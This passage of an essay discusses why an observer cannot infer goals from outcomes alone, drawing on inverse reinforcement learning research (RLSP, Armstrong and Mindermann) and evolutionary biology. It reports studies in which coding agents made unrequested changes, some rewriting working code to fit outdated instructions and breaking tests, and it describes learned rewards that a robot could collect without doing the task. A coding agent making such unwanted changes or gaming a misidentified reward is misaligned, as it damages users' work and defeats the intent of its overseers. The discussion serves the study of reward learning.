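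An algorithm of this kind is therefore likely to mistake a side effect for a target when the side effect is more common in pasts that serve the real target than in aimless ones, when the model's dynamics and other features don't otherwise explain it, and when the evidence includes no cases where it varies independently of the target. If the side effect is rarer in pasts that serve the target, the algorithm gives it a negative weight and infers that the person wanted less of it.

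Algorithms that learn from people's preferences between examples of behaviour have the same weakness. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested the effect of removing irrelevant features a few at a time. In a simulated task called Reacher, performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features remaining, and the learned reward encouraged the robot to spin fast. In a feeding task, removing them did not help. The main misleading feature there was the distance between the spoon and its target, which was also part of what mattered. Removing irrelevant features therefore does not always solve the problem, even when the designer knows which ones they are.

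### Features of the route

The carpets, which lay on Alice's way to the door, are the simplest case. The error stayed small because, as Shah and colleagues point out, the room would end up looking the same whatever Alice thought of carpets.

In biology, the counterpart is genetic hitchhiking. A gene variant that does nothing can spread because it sits close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome, and offspring tend to inherit the two together. Caliendo, Gerber and Pfenninger (2026), in *Enhancing detection of polygenic adaptation*, simulated the evolution of midges under selection and tested several methods of finding the selected sites in the genome. They had chosen those sites themselves, so they could check every mistake. Most of the false alarms from their best method lay in regions that did contain a selected site. They regard this as an advantage, because it narrows the search for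 later, more precise methods. Similarly, if we wrongly infer that Alice likes carpets, the mistake still suggests that what she wanted lay along the carpeted routes.

### Costs of success

In the room with the battery-powered train, RLSP inferred from the missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The two preferences are nearly indistinguishable in that room because she used up the battery by putting it in the train. Both also lead to the same action there, so the error did no harm. But if someone sent a robot with that reward to the shops, it would have a reason not to buy batteries.

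When people spend money on any goal, the drop in their savings can be mistaken for something they wanted. An algorithm given data on a family's falling savings during a kitchen renovation might infer that the family wanted to have less money.

Natural selection can make harmful mutations more common too. *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome* (Chun and Fay, 2011) compared harmful and neutral variants across the genome. Regions with signs of recent hitchhiking had fewer neutral variants than other regions but about as many harmful ones. Chun and Fay concluded that selection for beneficial mutations had removed some nearby harmful mutations and made others more common. A biologist who assumed that every spreading variant was useful would look for benefits in a mutation that causes disease. The parallel with the battery is loose, because the battery powered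 the train and the harmful mutation contributed nothing.

Sometimes a trait harms one individual and benefits another. A fetus releases hormones into its mother's blood, and some of them raise her blood sugar and blood pressure, which increases birth weight. According to *Nausea, vomiting and conflict in pregnancy*, evolutionary theory predicts mildly harmful or unpleasant effects on the mother in such a system, provided the fetus gains enough overall. The benefit that explains these effects may therefore go to the fetus rather than the mother.

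### Passing stages of a plan

Suppose a robot arrives the day before Alice moves house and finds her rooms full of packed boxes. RLSP assumes that her plans ended when the robot arrived, so it can't explain the packing by tomorrow's move. Because aimless behavior would almost never produce forty sealed boxes, the algorithm would infer with great confidence that Alice likes living among boxes. Effort is usually good evidence of what people care about, but here every extra box strengthens the wrong conclusion.

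Most homes have smaller examples, such as the two Collin and Ayub mention: a mug on the worktop and a vacuum cleaner left out, perhaps because the hall still needs vacuuming. The model by Chandra and colleagues assumes that people are on their way to a goal, so it could explain the boxes, but only if moving house were on its list of possible goals.

Evolving populations are also often still short of the trait values that selection favours. In simulations by Caliendo and colleagues, selection kept favouring higher values of a trait. On a scale where 0 is the ancestral average and 1 means that every beneficial variant has taken over, populations with 500 selected sites had reached 0.20 after 10 generations and 0.80 after 60. None of the simulated populations reached 1. A biologist who treated generation 10 as the endpoint would badly underestimate the trait value that selection favoured. Yet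 the selected sites were easier to find at generation 40 than at generation 60, even though the trait was further from its optimum, because near the optimum the remaining changes increasingly resembled random drift.

Other states recur but never become permanent. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance of avian brood parasites* models birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. If rejecting a foreign egg harms the host less than raising the chick, the number of accepting hosts can rise and fall in cycles. If rejection does more harm, accepting is always the host's best choice and the population settles there. A biologist who visits once and finds hosts raising foreign chicks could be seeing either a phase of a cycle or a stable outcome. Biologists still debate whether real hosts and parasites go through such cycles.

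### Ordinary processes missing from the model

Dust settles on a vase without anyone's help. If an algorithm's features include dust but its dynamics do not include settling, it has to explain a dusty vase in some other way, and Alice is the only other cause it has. Say it starts with a probability of 0.1 that she wants the vase dusty. It expects to find dust with probability 0.9 if she wants it and 0.05 if she doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives

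P(wanted | dusty) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

Once the model knows that dust settles by itself, it expects a dusty vase in either case, and the two likelihoods become 0.99 and 0.95:

P(wanted | dusty) = (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.099 / 0.954 ≈ 0.10

The algorithm now learns almost nothing from the dust. The correction does not require an accurate theory of dust. If the model assumed only that half of all unwanted dust stays where it falls, changing 0.05 to 0.5 and leaving 0.9 as it was, the probability would drop to 0.17. A clean vase, however, becomes informative, because somebody must have wiped it.

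Lindner and colleagues describe the general task as separating what the user could not control from what she deliberately designed. Dust fits neither category, because Alice could have wiped it off but didn't. That is weak evidence that she doesn't mind it much.

An observer with no model of the world's dynamics could only look for regularities. Most cliffs have no warning signs, so it might conclude that people prefer cliffs without them.

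People can mistake a side effect for a target when they overlook the process that produced it. Darwin discusses a possible case in the 1869 text of *On the Origin of Species*, reproduced by Darwin Online. He observes that people generally regard the bare skin on a vulture's head as an adaptation for feeding on rotting flesh. He says it may be, but the rotting matter might also have acted on the skin directly. He urges caution because the male turkey, which feeds cleanly, also has a bare head. The turkey is evidence against both explanations, so finding an ordinary process that could have produced a feature does not show that it did.

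### Structural necessities

Some features accompany the target because of physics or the way the task is built, and watching people succeed can't separate the two. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses a test in which a robot must cross a grid to a goal square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the robot moves and calms when it stops. In runs where the robot goes straight to the goal and stops, still water is a very good sign of success. But the robot can calm the water by stopping anywhere, so if it had learned to value still water, it could collect its reward without leaving the starting square.

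The water always goes still when the robot stops at the goal, but it would also go still if the robot stopped elsewhere. A recording of a robot that stopped halfway and failed would show still water without success. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives a similar example from driving, in which the brake indicator comes on when a driver brakes, but she does not brake in order to turn it on.

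Biological spandrels are side effects that can be mistaken for targets, and so is the way the sutures of the mammalian skull ease birth, an example Darwin discussed. A zoologist who studied only live-bearing mammals might never have doubted that the sutures were for birth. But birds and egg-laying reptiles have them too, which suggests that they did not arise for that purpose.

### Relics and changed uses

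Software preserves old decisions long after the reasons for them have gone. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, studied how this affects coding agents, AI systems that read and edit software on their own. They asked four agents to add a function to a small web service in which some detail could be written in two equally correct ways. For example, the agent could convert priority codes into labels with a lookup table or a chain of if-statements. With no existing code to imitate, the agents chose the table in 59 of 60 runs. When all the existing functions used the chain, they chose the table in none of 60. Across six such choices, the agents gave up their own default in 359 of 360 runs.

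Copying the local style is usually sensible, and the agents in these runs were told to follow existing conventions. The result shows how easily a leftover pattern can spread, even if the agents didn't think anyone wanted the chain. The chain may have come from an obsolete requirement or one developer's taste, and it's rarely clear from the code which. Each new copy makes the pattern look more deliberate to the next reader.

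An old example's influence also depended on its location. In one setting, the agent followed a single example in the file that lists tasks in 11 of 15 runs, but followed two examples in the neighbouring files in none. Agents followed three examples in files for the same kind of data in 96% of runs, compared with 4% for three examples in files for another kind. Proximity is a reasonable guide to relevance, but the nearest file can contain an old habit as easily as a considered decision.

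Written instructions can tell agents which convention is wanted, but they can go out of date just as code can. When Zhu and colleagues added a rule that gave a new convention priority over the old code, the agents followed it successfully in 59 of 60 runs, compared with only 38 when they had a code example without the rule. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects, each with an instruction file that asked for one convention and code that consistently used another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. OpenAI's Codex CLI went further in a quarter of its 80 runs and changed working code to fit the outdated file. In 17 of those 20 runs, the changes broke tests that came with the project.

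Xu and Wu attribute this to developers training models to give instructions more authority than the contents of the files they open. When the researchers added one sentence that gave existing code precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. This fits their explanation and suggests that the agents were obeying the instruction file, whatever they believed about its purpose. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" may once have described the code accurately, but it is worded as a command, which made it harder to notice that it was out of date. The mismatch between the file and the code also doesn't show which is older. A team that had just decided to switch to print would create the same conflict, and then the agents would be right to follow the file.

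A request can also remain open after the requester no longer wants the change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 tasks in which the code needed no change, such as reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. Even state-of-the-art models proposed unwanted changes in 35 to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards action, since the agents held back only when the instructions presented doing nothing as a way to succeed.

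Biologists have also proposed relics. In the lowland forests of Central America, some trees bear large fruits with nutritious pulp and heavily protected seeds. Much of the crop rots on the tree, and tree-dwelling animals show little interest in it. *Seed Dispersal Anachronisms* recounts Janzen and Martin's hypothesis that these fruits evolved to attract large mammals that are now extinct, such as ground sloths and native horses. Introduced horses and cattle eat the fallen fruit eagerly, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But later researchers have challenged it, and explaining a trait by something that no longer exists can be as convenient as any of the stories Gould and Lewontin criticized.

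An exaptation has a real use today, but it invites a different error, which is to assume that this use explains its origin. Someone who keeps umbrellas in an old milk churn does want the churn there, but a robot that bought her a second churn for more umbrellas would have misunderstood why she has the first.

### Joint results of different aims

Alice likes the house at 18 degrees and Bob likes it at 22, so they keep it at 20. An algorithm that assumes a single occupant will infer that this person wants 20 degrees, and when Bob goes away for a week it will keep the house too warm for Alice. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit, because many people shape any realistic environment and each constrains the others.

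Genes within a single body can conflict in this way. Some are active only if they come from the father and others only if they come from the mother, and selection favors a different level of demand on the mother for each group. *Why and How Imprinted Genes Drive Fetal Programming* describes a tug-of-war in which typical development falls somewhere between the two optima. If one side stops pulling, both lose, because each has evolved to pull against the other. The resulting disorders still reveal which way each side was pulling, much as Bob's absence would reveal Alice's preference if she could reach the thermostat.

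The timing of birth may be another compromise. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (Furness, 2025) reviews evidence that offspring benefit from a slightly longer pregnancy than is best for the mother, and that the genes of both influence its length. If so, the usual date of birth need not be ideal for either.

### The dispute over Beer's slogan

The same problem arises with institutions. Stafford Beer was a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. He maintained that the purpose of a system is what it does. This is sound advice if it means looking at an organisation's behaviour before its mission statement, but taken literally it would count every persistent side effect as a target.

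In 2025 the American blogger Scott Alexander attacked the literal reading by arguing that, by Beer's standard, a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients and the New York bus system exists to emit carbon dioxide. Many readers replied, and Alexander (2025) answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title abbreviates the slogan. The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it has a hidden purpose at which it succeeds. Alexander agreed, but objected that the slogan allows no other explanation.

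Others preferred Beer's negative version, that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. Alexander's counterexample was Iranian intelligence, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. If we assume that it is trying to keep them out, we can predict that it will question security staff and intercept communications, but without that assumption we can predict very little. He applied the same reasoning to the hospital. Its managers would welcome a cheap way to raise the cure rate, but if the rate were heading for 70%, they would fire anyone who proposed a way to bring it back to 66%.

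This is the strongest of Alexander's arguments, because it replaces a quarrel about words with a question about what the organisation would do if circumstances changed. A commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed a related test, which asks whether the system would willingly switch to producing the good effect without the bad one. Alexander liked the test but saw a difficulty. A charity's donors and staff might gladly stop paying its chief executive if the poor got just as much help, while the chief executive would not. The charity's conduct is a compromise between them, so the test has no single answer for the system as a whole.

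He made the same point about homelessness in San Francisco. Some groups there build shelters, and others try to stop the police from forcing homeless people into them. Both do what they claim to do, but together they prolong a problem that neither wants. High house prices also have many causes, including residents who want quiet suburbs, environmentalists who protect open land, campaigners against gentrification and investors who leave homes empty. A critic who uses the slogan can pick the result he dislikes most and call it the purpose of the whole system.

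Reddy (2025), in *Come On Scott Alexander*, offered the most careful defence of the slogan. Reddy argues that goals belong to individuals and depend on their mental states, whereas purposes belong to systems. Founders, leaders and staff may all have different goals, so it is unclear whose would count as the institution's purpose. Reddy concedes that the slogan does not fit the hospital or the Ukrainian army, another of Alexander's examples, because hard constraints produce their failures. It works better where incentives produce the result. If a civil service says it exists to deliver rapid change but rewards caution, caution better describes its purpose. The test is whether a different structure could have produced a different outcome.

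Reddy is right that an institution's purpose need not match anyone's goal, and that incentives are better evidence of purpose than announcements. But the test counts some side effects as purposes. New York could reduce its emissions with a different structure, one that ran cleaner buses, but this shows only that somebody accepted the emissions, not that they are a purpose. Reddy's own examples of purpose, a thermostat and a bird's wings, also depend on more than what these things do. A thermostat uses electricity as reliably as it regulates temperature, but we call regulation its purpose because the thermostat responds when the temperature drifts. We say that wings are for flight, rather than for casting shadows, because selection favoured flying.

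One of Alexander's commenters quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who advised inferring a system's purpose from its behaviour over time instead of its stated goals. Alexander accepted this usage for systems that nobody designed. Observing a system over time is also better than looking at a single result, because it shows what the system corrects and what it leaves alone.

### Missed targets

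The same arithmetic also predicts what an algorithm will overlook. If a feature is equally common in pasts where the person acted purposefully and pasts where they acted aimlessly, its weight stays near zero, however much the person cares about it. This is why RLSP ignored the vase far from Alice's route. Suppose an indifferent Alice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it at each step. It would still be whole after 20 steps with probability 0.998, so finding it intact would raise the probability that she cares from 0.5 to only 0.5005.

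Shah and colleagues give a more serious example. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but nobody put it there for them and it remains despite what they do, so nothing in their behaviour would lead RLSP to infer the preference. If the algorithm did not recognize carbon dioxide as a side effect of heating and transport, it could even infer that people want more of it, since there is more in pasts where people pursue their aims than in pasts where they do nothing. RLSP also leaves out evolution, which fitted human lungs to the existing atmosphere. Shah and colleagues consider this minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable systems.

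A target can also be hard to detect in the outcome because other demands compete with it. Bob may want a clean room but be too busy to clean it. An algorithm that accounted for his workload would at least avoid concluding that he likes the mess.

Missed targets are easy to confuse with things a person doesn't care about. RLSP gave the carpets a weight of nearly zero when Alice could have started anywhere, and it gave the distant vase a similar weight when it knew where she had started. The single best guess is therefore almost the same for the carpets, which Alice probably doesn't care about, as for the vase, on which there is no evidence. A range of plausible weights would distinguish them, because it would be narrower for the carpets.

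## Why the outcome alone cannot settle what was wanted

A more accurate model of the room would prevent many of these errors. But even if an observer knew exactly how the room worked, many different goals could explain its state.

The most extreme reward function that fits an outcome gives 1 to the exact state the observer found and 0 to every other state. Someone with that goal would have tried to produce exactly that state, whatever it was. Suppose Alice put ten books on a shelf, where they could go in 3,628,800 different orders. If she wanted the books on the shelf and didn't care about their order, she had a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of producing the order we see. If she wanted precisely this order and made no mistakes, the probability was 1. An algorithm that simply chose the reward function under which the observed state was most probable would therefore choose one that rewards only this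 order, so that moving any book would lower the reward.

A prior can prevent this, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.01 that Alice wanted some exact order, and divides it equally among all the possible orders. Each order's small share cancels out its advantage in explaining the shelf, so the probability that she wanted an exact order is still 0.01 after the observer sees the books. Now suppose the observer had reserved half of that 0.01 for alphabetical order, and the books turn out to be alphabetical. The probability that she wanted them that way rises above 0.999. The observer can conclude this only by already believing that people are fond of alphabetical order, which no single shelf could have shown. RLSP avoids the exact-state reward in a similar way, because its designers chose a few features in advance and it can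 score a room only by those.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Watching Alice work would tell the observer more than seeing the finished room. But Ng and Russell noted in their 2000 paper that even a complete record of someone's behaviour does not determine the reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, no action is better than any other, so every policy, or rule for what to do in each state, is optimal. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a clear margin. Rawat and Rust discuss the criticism that this treats the person's behaviour as much better than the alternatives. Someone who slightly prefers the garden path would appear to prefer it strongly.

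The noisily rational model rules out the zero reward for anyone whose behaviour isn't random, but it still can't separate the scale of the rewards from β. Adding a constant to the reward for every step also doesn't change the predicted behaviour, provided Alice always takes the same number of steps. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that this condition matters. If Alice can leave when she likes and gets a reward of −1 for each step, she will hurry, but adding 2 to the reward for every step will make her dawdle.

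A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is Alice's action, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that measures how much she values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Suppose γ is 1, carpets have a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. Alice now gains 5 units when she steps onto a carpet and loses 5 when she steps off, so a carpeted route to the door has the same total reward as before. We would predict the same walk whether we described her as indifferent to carpets or as someone who loves stepping onto them and hates stepping off. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, in a single environment, a noisily rational person's behaviour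 identifies the reward only up to a change of this kind. Shaping scores the step from one state to the next. RLSP excludes most such changes by scoring states alone, which is another assumption that its designers supplied.

These ambiguities do little harm while the robot stays in one house, because the same actions are best there under all the equivalent rewards, but they can cause trouble when it moves to another. An observer might have recorded Alice's bonus for stepping onto a carpet as a bonus for walking north from the sofa, because the carpet was north of the sofa. In a house with stairs there instead, that bonus would give the robot a reason to go down them.

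Observing the same person in several environments helps. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in where each action leads, the learned reward will work in new ones even when the observer can't identify it completely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are slightly mistaken about their objective, or more or less erratic than the observer assumes. With enough data, the learned reward then transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour does. The result does not cover people who never make random errors, because the frequency of errors shows how much better one option is than another. If β is 1, taking the better of two routes 73% of the time shows that it is better by about one unit, while always taking it shows only that it is better.

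### When the person may be irrational

People also make mistakes that are not random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about those mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into a policy π. The observer sees π = p(R) but not R or p. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly.

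Even so, every reward function remains possible. Consider an Alice who walks around the vase because she wants it whole. Another Alice might want it broken but be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the plan that serves her wishes worst, and she would take exactly the same steps. So would an Alice who wants nothing at all and merely follows that policy. In symbols, the three are

(p, R), (−p, −R) and (p_π, 0)

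The planner −p treats any reward as p would treat its opposite, so the two minus signs cancel. The planner p_π produces π whatever the reward. A fourth Alice wants, at every moment, only to do what she is about to do. Her reward is 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other.

A robot helping the first Alice would protect the vase, while one helping the second would smash it. Observing Alice in new environments would not distinguish the two, because the anti-rational Alice behaves like the rational one in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss. Behaviour alone cannot rule out that reward function.

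Most of the paper explains why preferring the simplest explanation fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any pair that fits Alice's behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanation in which Alice wants nothing is almost that simple, because it needs only the program for the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward. The explanation in which she is anti-rational adds little more than two minus signs to the true one.

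The true account is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how biased each decision was. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to separate the effect of the number from the desire for chocolate. Behaviour alone doesn't determine how to do this, since people from different cultures explain the same actions differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices were rational.

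Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a small difference in length can matter a great deal. If the true account is 20 bits longer than an empty one, the odds against it are about a million to one, and observing the behaviour doesn't change them because both accounts predict the same behaviour. If the anti-rational account is 2 bits longer than the true one, it still receives a fifth of their combined probability. These lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true account was the shortest, but they would have to know the true account first.

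The perfectly anti-rational Alice seems the least troubling part of this result. Wanting something partly means tending to bring it about, so it is doubtful that anyone could want vases broken and unfailingly protect them. The argument is stronger for ordinary mistakes, where both explanations are believable. Bob's room could be messy because he doesn't mind mess or because he keeps putting off the cleaning.

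### Learning how people go wrong

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. Most of us would say the student underestimated the work. An observer using a model that allows only for random errors cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. An observer who thought the student overvalued immediate pleasures might infer a love of writing late into the night, and a robot might then delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

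Armstrong and Mindermann answer that observers need what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried out two assumptions. The first was that the observer already knows the person's goal in some tasks. A neural network learns from those tasks how the person turns goals into actions. The algorithm then keeps the network fixed and searches for rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour in other tasks. The second assumption was that the person plans fairly well. The algorithm is biased towards near-optimal planners, which makes it less likely to settle on the anti-rational explanation.

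They tested both on simulated people with biases, such as overconfidence about risk and an inability to see distant rewards. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy was far larger than the gain from learning the bias. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers should combine learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

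Better networks might shrink the loss, but both methods also assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This may not hold, since someone who always underestimates how long writing takes may judge cooking times very well. The first method also does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because somebody has to supply the known goals. This is often a modest requirement. For example, we can be fairly confident that a person in a chess tournament wants to win, and we can then learn something about how she plans from her blunders.

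*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring goals from imperfect behaviour treated that behaviour as fixed, and studies people who are still learning. Someone in a new kitchen may open the wrong cupboard for a week, and an observer who ignored that she was still learning would think she liked opening it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that if a person has some chance of taking every available action, some reward always explains the behaviour as noisily rational. A convention can then select one of the rewards that fit, but if the person isn't actually noisily rational, the selected reward need not be hers. Suppose Alice means to hang up her keys but forgets 70% of the time and leaves them on the table. Fitting the model with β = 1 would suggest that she prefers the table by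 about 0.85 units, and more data would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Beliefs cause a similar problem. A commuter who wrongly thinks that a bridge is closed will avoid it, just as someone who hates the bridge would. The two explanations predict different behaviour only once the commuter learns that the bridge is open. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when a model omits a person's beliefs and constraints, the learned reward can absorb them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an observer can only partly infer an agent's picture of the world from its behaviour, which limits how well the observer can predict what the agent will do when circumstances change.

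### Traits that always occur together

Biologists face a version of the planner problem when they use optimality models, which assume a target and some constraints and derive the best available outcome. Imagine a parent bird that flies for 36 seconds on each trip and spends kn² seconds catching n insects, since each catch is harder with a fuller beak. If selection favoured bringing food as fast as possible, the bird should maximize

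n / (36 + kn²)

The best number is 6/√k, or six insects if k is 1. If the birds bring four, a biologist could reject the supposed target, or could raise k to 2.25, which makes four the best number. The second response may be correct, because beaks do fill up. But some value of k would fit whatever number the birds brought, so the match is no evidence for the target until somebody has measured k by timing the birds. An unknown planner creates the same problem, because assumptions about it can also be adjusted to explain whatever the target doesn't.

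The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made a more radical argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If the two traits always occur together in a population, they correlate equally with reproductive success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection can respond only to such correlations, so the theory cannot explain how there could be selection for pumping and not for thumping.

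Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that a breeder can distinguish targets from side effects, because a breeder has a mind. Animals bred for better wool or more milk also acquired curly tails and floppy ears, and we can ask the breeders which traits they wanted. In the wild there is nobody to ask, though general laws about which traits succeed might let us make the same distinction. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini doubted that such laws exist, because a trait's value depends on so many details of the creature and its surroundings.

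The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher took Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini to be denying that there is any fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini called that view preposterous. They agreed that biologists can test linked traits separately, just as you can try whisky and ice separately to find out which makes you tipsy. They objected that the theory of natural selection offers no mechanism by which selection itself could distinguish the traits. Block and Kitcher answered that it doesn't need one. A dark wing helps a moth survive by hiding it from birds, and this is enough to distinguish dark colour from a harmless trait that happens to accompany it.

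Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, gave much the same answer in more detail. By his definition, there is selection for a trait if having it causes greater reproductive success. Pumping blood does this and thumping does not, whether or not the two ever occur separately. He also denied that dependence on circumstances rules out general laws. For example, there is a law of gravity even though the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass of the Sun, the Moon and everything else.

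His biological example was Ronald Fisher's theory of the sex ratio. Suppose a population of 80 males and 20 females produces 100 young. Each has one father and one mother, so males average 1.25 offspring and females average 5. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will have more grandchildren, so selection favors producing daughters. This explanation holds for any population that meets the conditions, and we can use it to predict what would happen if the ratio were different.

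Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", then saying that a trait caused success because selection favoured it explains nothing. The objection would work if biologists used selection to explain why hearts help animals to survive, but they use it to explain why hearts became common. It is not true by definition that animals with hearts left more young, that the young inherited the hearts, and that the trait spread as a result. Reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, Richard Lewontin, co-author of the spandrels paper, warned that metaphors can mislead even scientists, and gave "natural selection" as the most influential example. Darwin had borrowed the idea from breeders, who choose consciously, and asking how selection distinguishes pumping from thumping takes that comparison too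 literally.

So the argument fails as a criticism of natural selection, but someone who saw only the outcome still could not tell whether the heart's pumping or its thumping had mattered. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that scientists can find out by suppressing one of the possible causes, examining the mechanism, or asking the builder if there is one.

Their exchange with Sober about the toy that sorts balls also shows why Alice is a harder case. They objected that the toy's purpose depends on its user, since one person sieves flour to get the smallest pieces and another pans for gold to get the largest. Sober agreed. The toy selects for size, but whether it selects for small balls or large ones depends on which the user wants. Since we don't know Alice's measure of success, we could understand perfectly how she sorts her possessions and still not know whether she is keeping the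 things in the box by the door or throwing them away.

No amount of further behaviour would exclude the perfectly anti-rational Alice, whose answers to questions would be reversed as well. But if we assume that people mostly pursue what they want, and make mistakes of roughly familiar kinds, five kinds of added information can separate goals that fit the same outcome:

- A null model estimates how often the feature would have appeared if nobody had wanted it.
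- Quantitative fit compares the outcome with the exact amount that a supposed target predicts, under constraints that somebody has measured separately.
- Independent cases show whether the feature appears again where the same target is at work, and whether it is missing elsewhere.
- An intervention changes one of two linked features while leaving the other as it was.
- Testimony is what people report about their own aims.

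## Testing whether the feature would have arisen anyway

A null model describes what an observer would see if nothing had favoured the feature. To build one, the observer chooses something measurable about the feature, leaves out the supposed preference, and keeps every other process that could have affected the result. The observer works out how often the model produces something at least as striking as the real outcome, and rejects the model if this seldom happens.

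Suppose all ten mugs on Alice's shelf have their handles pointing right. If each handle were equally likely to point left or right, this would happen on one shelf in 1,024. An observer could confidently reject that model and still be wrong to conclude that Alice cares about handles. She might be right-handed and, without thinking about it, put each mug down with its handle to the right 90% of the time, in which case all ten would point right 35% of the time. Rejecting a null model shows that it leaves something out, which may be a habit rather than a goal.

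Failing to reject a null hypothesis can be very weak evidence for it. With only two mugs, random placement would turn both handles to the right a quarter of the time, so the observer could not reject it even if Alice cared a lot about which way the handles faced. Twenty mugs with eleven handles to the right and nine to the left would be much better evidence that she doesn't care.

### Three explanations of the chin

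Humans are the only primates with a chin, a bony projection at the front of the lower jaw. Some biologists think it strengthens the jaw for chewing, while others have linked it to speech or to attracting mates. Still others see it as a by-product of changes elsewhere, such as smaller teeth. Von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, point out that all these explanations typically assume that selection drove the changes in the jaw. They instead used genetic drift as the null model, with direct selection and by-product as the alternatives.

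They used 532 skulls with matching lower jaws, from 15 species and subspecies of living apes, including humans. On each they measured 46 distances between fixed points, 22 on the skull and 24 on the jaw. Nine of the jaw distances describe the region of the chin. From these measurements and the apes' family tree, they estimated what the ancestor at each fork had looked like, and then calculated how far each branch had moved from its ancestor:

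D = (Nₑ / t) × (z₁ − z₀)′ W⁻¹ (z₁ − z₀)

Here z₀ and z₁ are the average measurements of the ancestor and the descendant. W describes how much the measurements vary within a group and how closely they vary together, scaled down to the variation that offspring inherit. Nₑ is the effective population size and t is the number of generations. Drift causes more change in smaller populations and over longer periods, so the formula gives less weight to change in those cases. With 46 measurements, drift alone would produce an average D of 46, with 90% of values between about 31 and 63. A value below this range suggests that selection limited change in the skull, and a value above it suggests that selection caused change.

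On the branch from the last common ancestor with chimpanzees to modern humans, D was 120. Nobody knows past population sizes exactly, so the researchers repeated the calculation with low and high estimates. Even the low estimate gave 94. Mountain gorillas also exceeded the range on the middle estimate, with 78, but were within it on the low one, with 45. On 23 of the 28 branches, the skull and jaw had changed less than expected from drift.

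This rules out drift as the whole explanation for the human skull and jaw together. It leaves open whether selection favoured anything about the chin, because the parts of a head vary together. The second step therefore estimates a selection gradient for each trait, which is the direct push on that trait once the effects of the others have been taken out:

β = W⁻¹ (z₁ − z₀)

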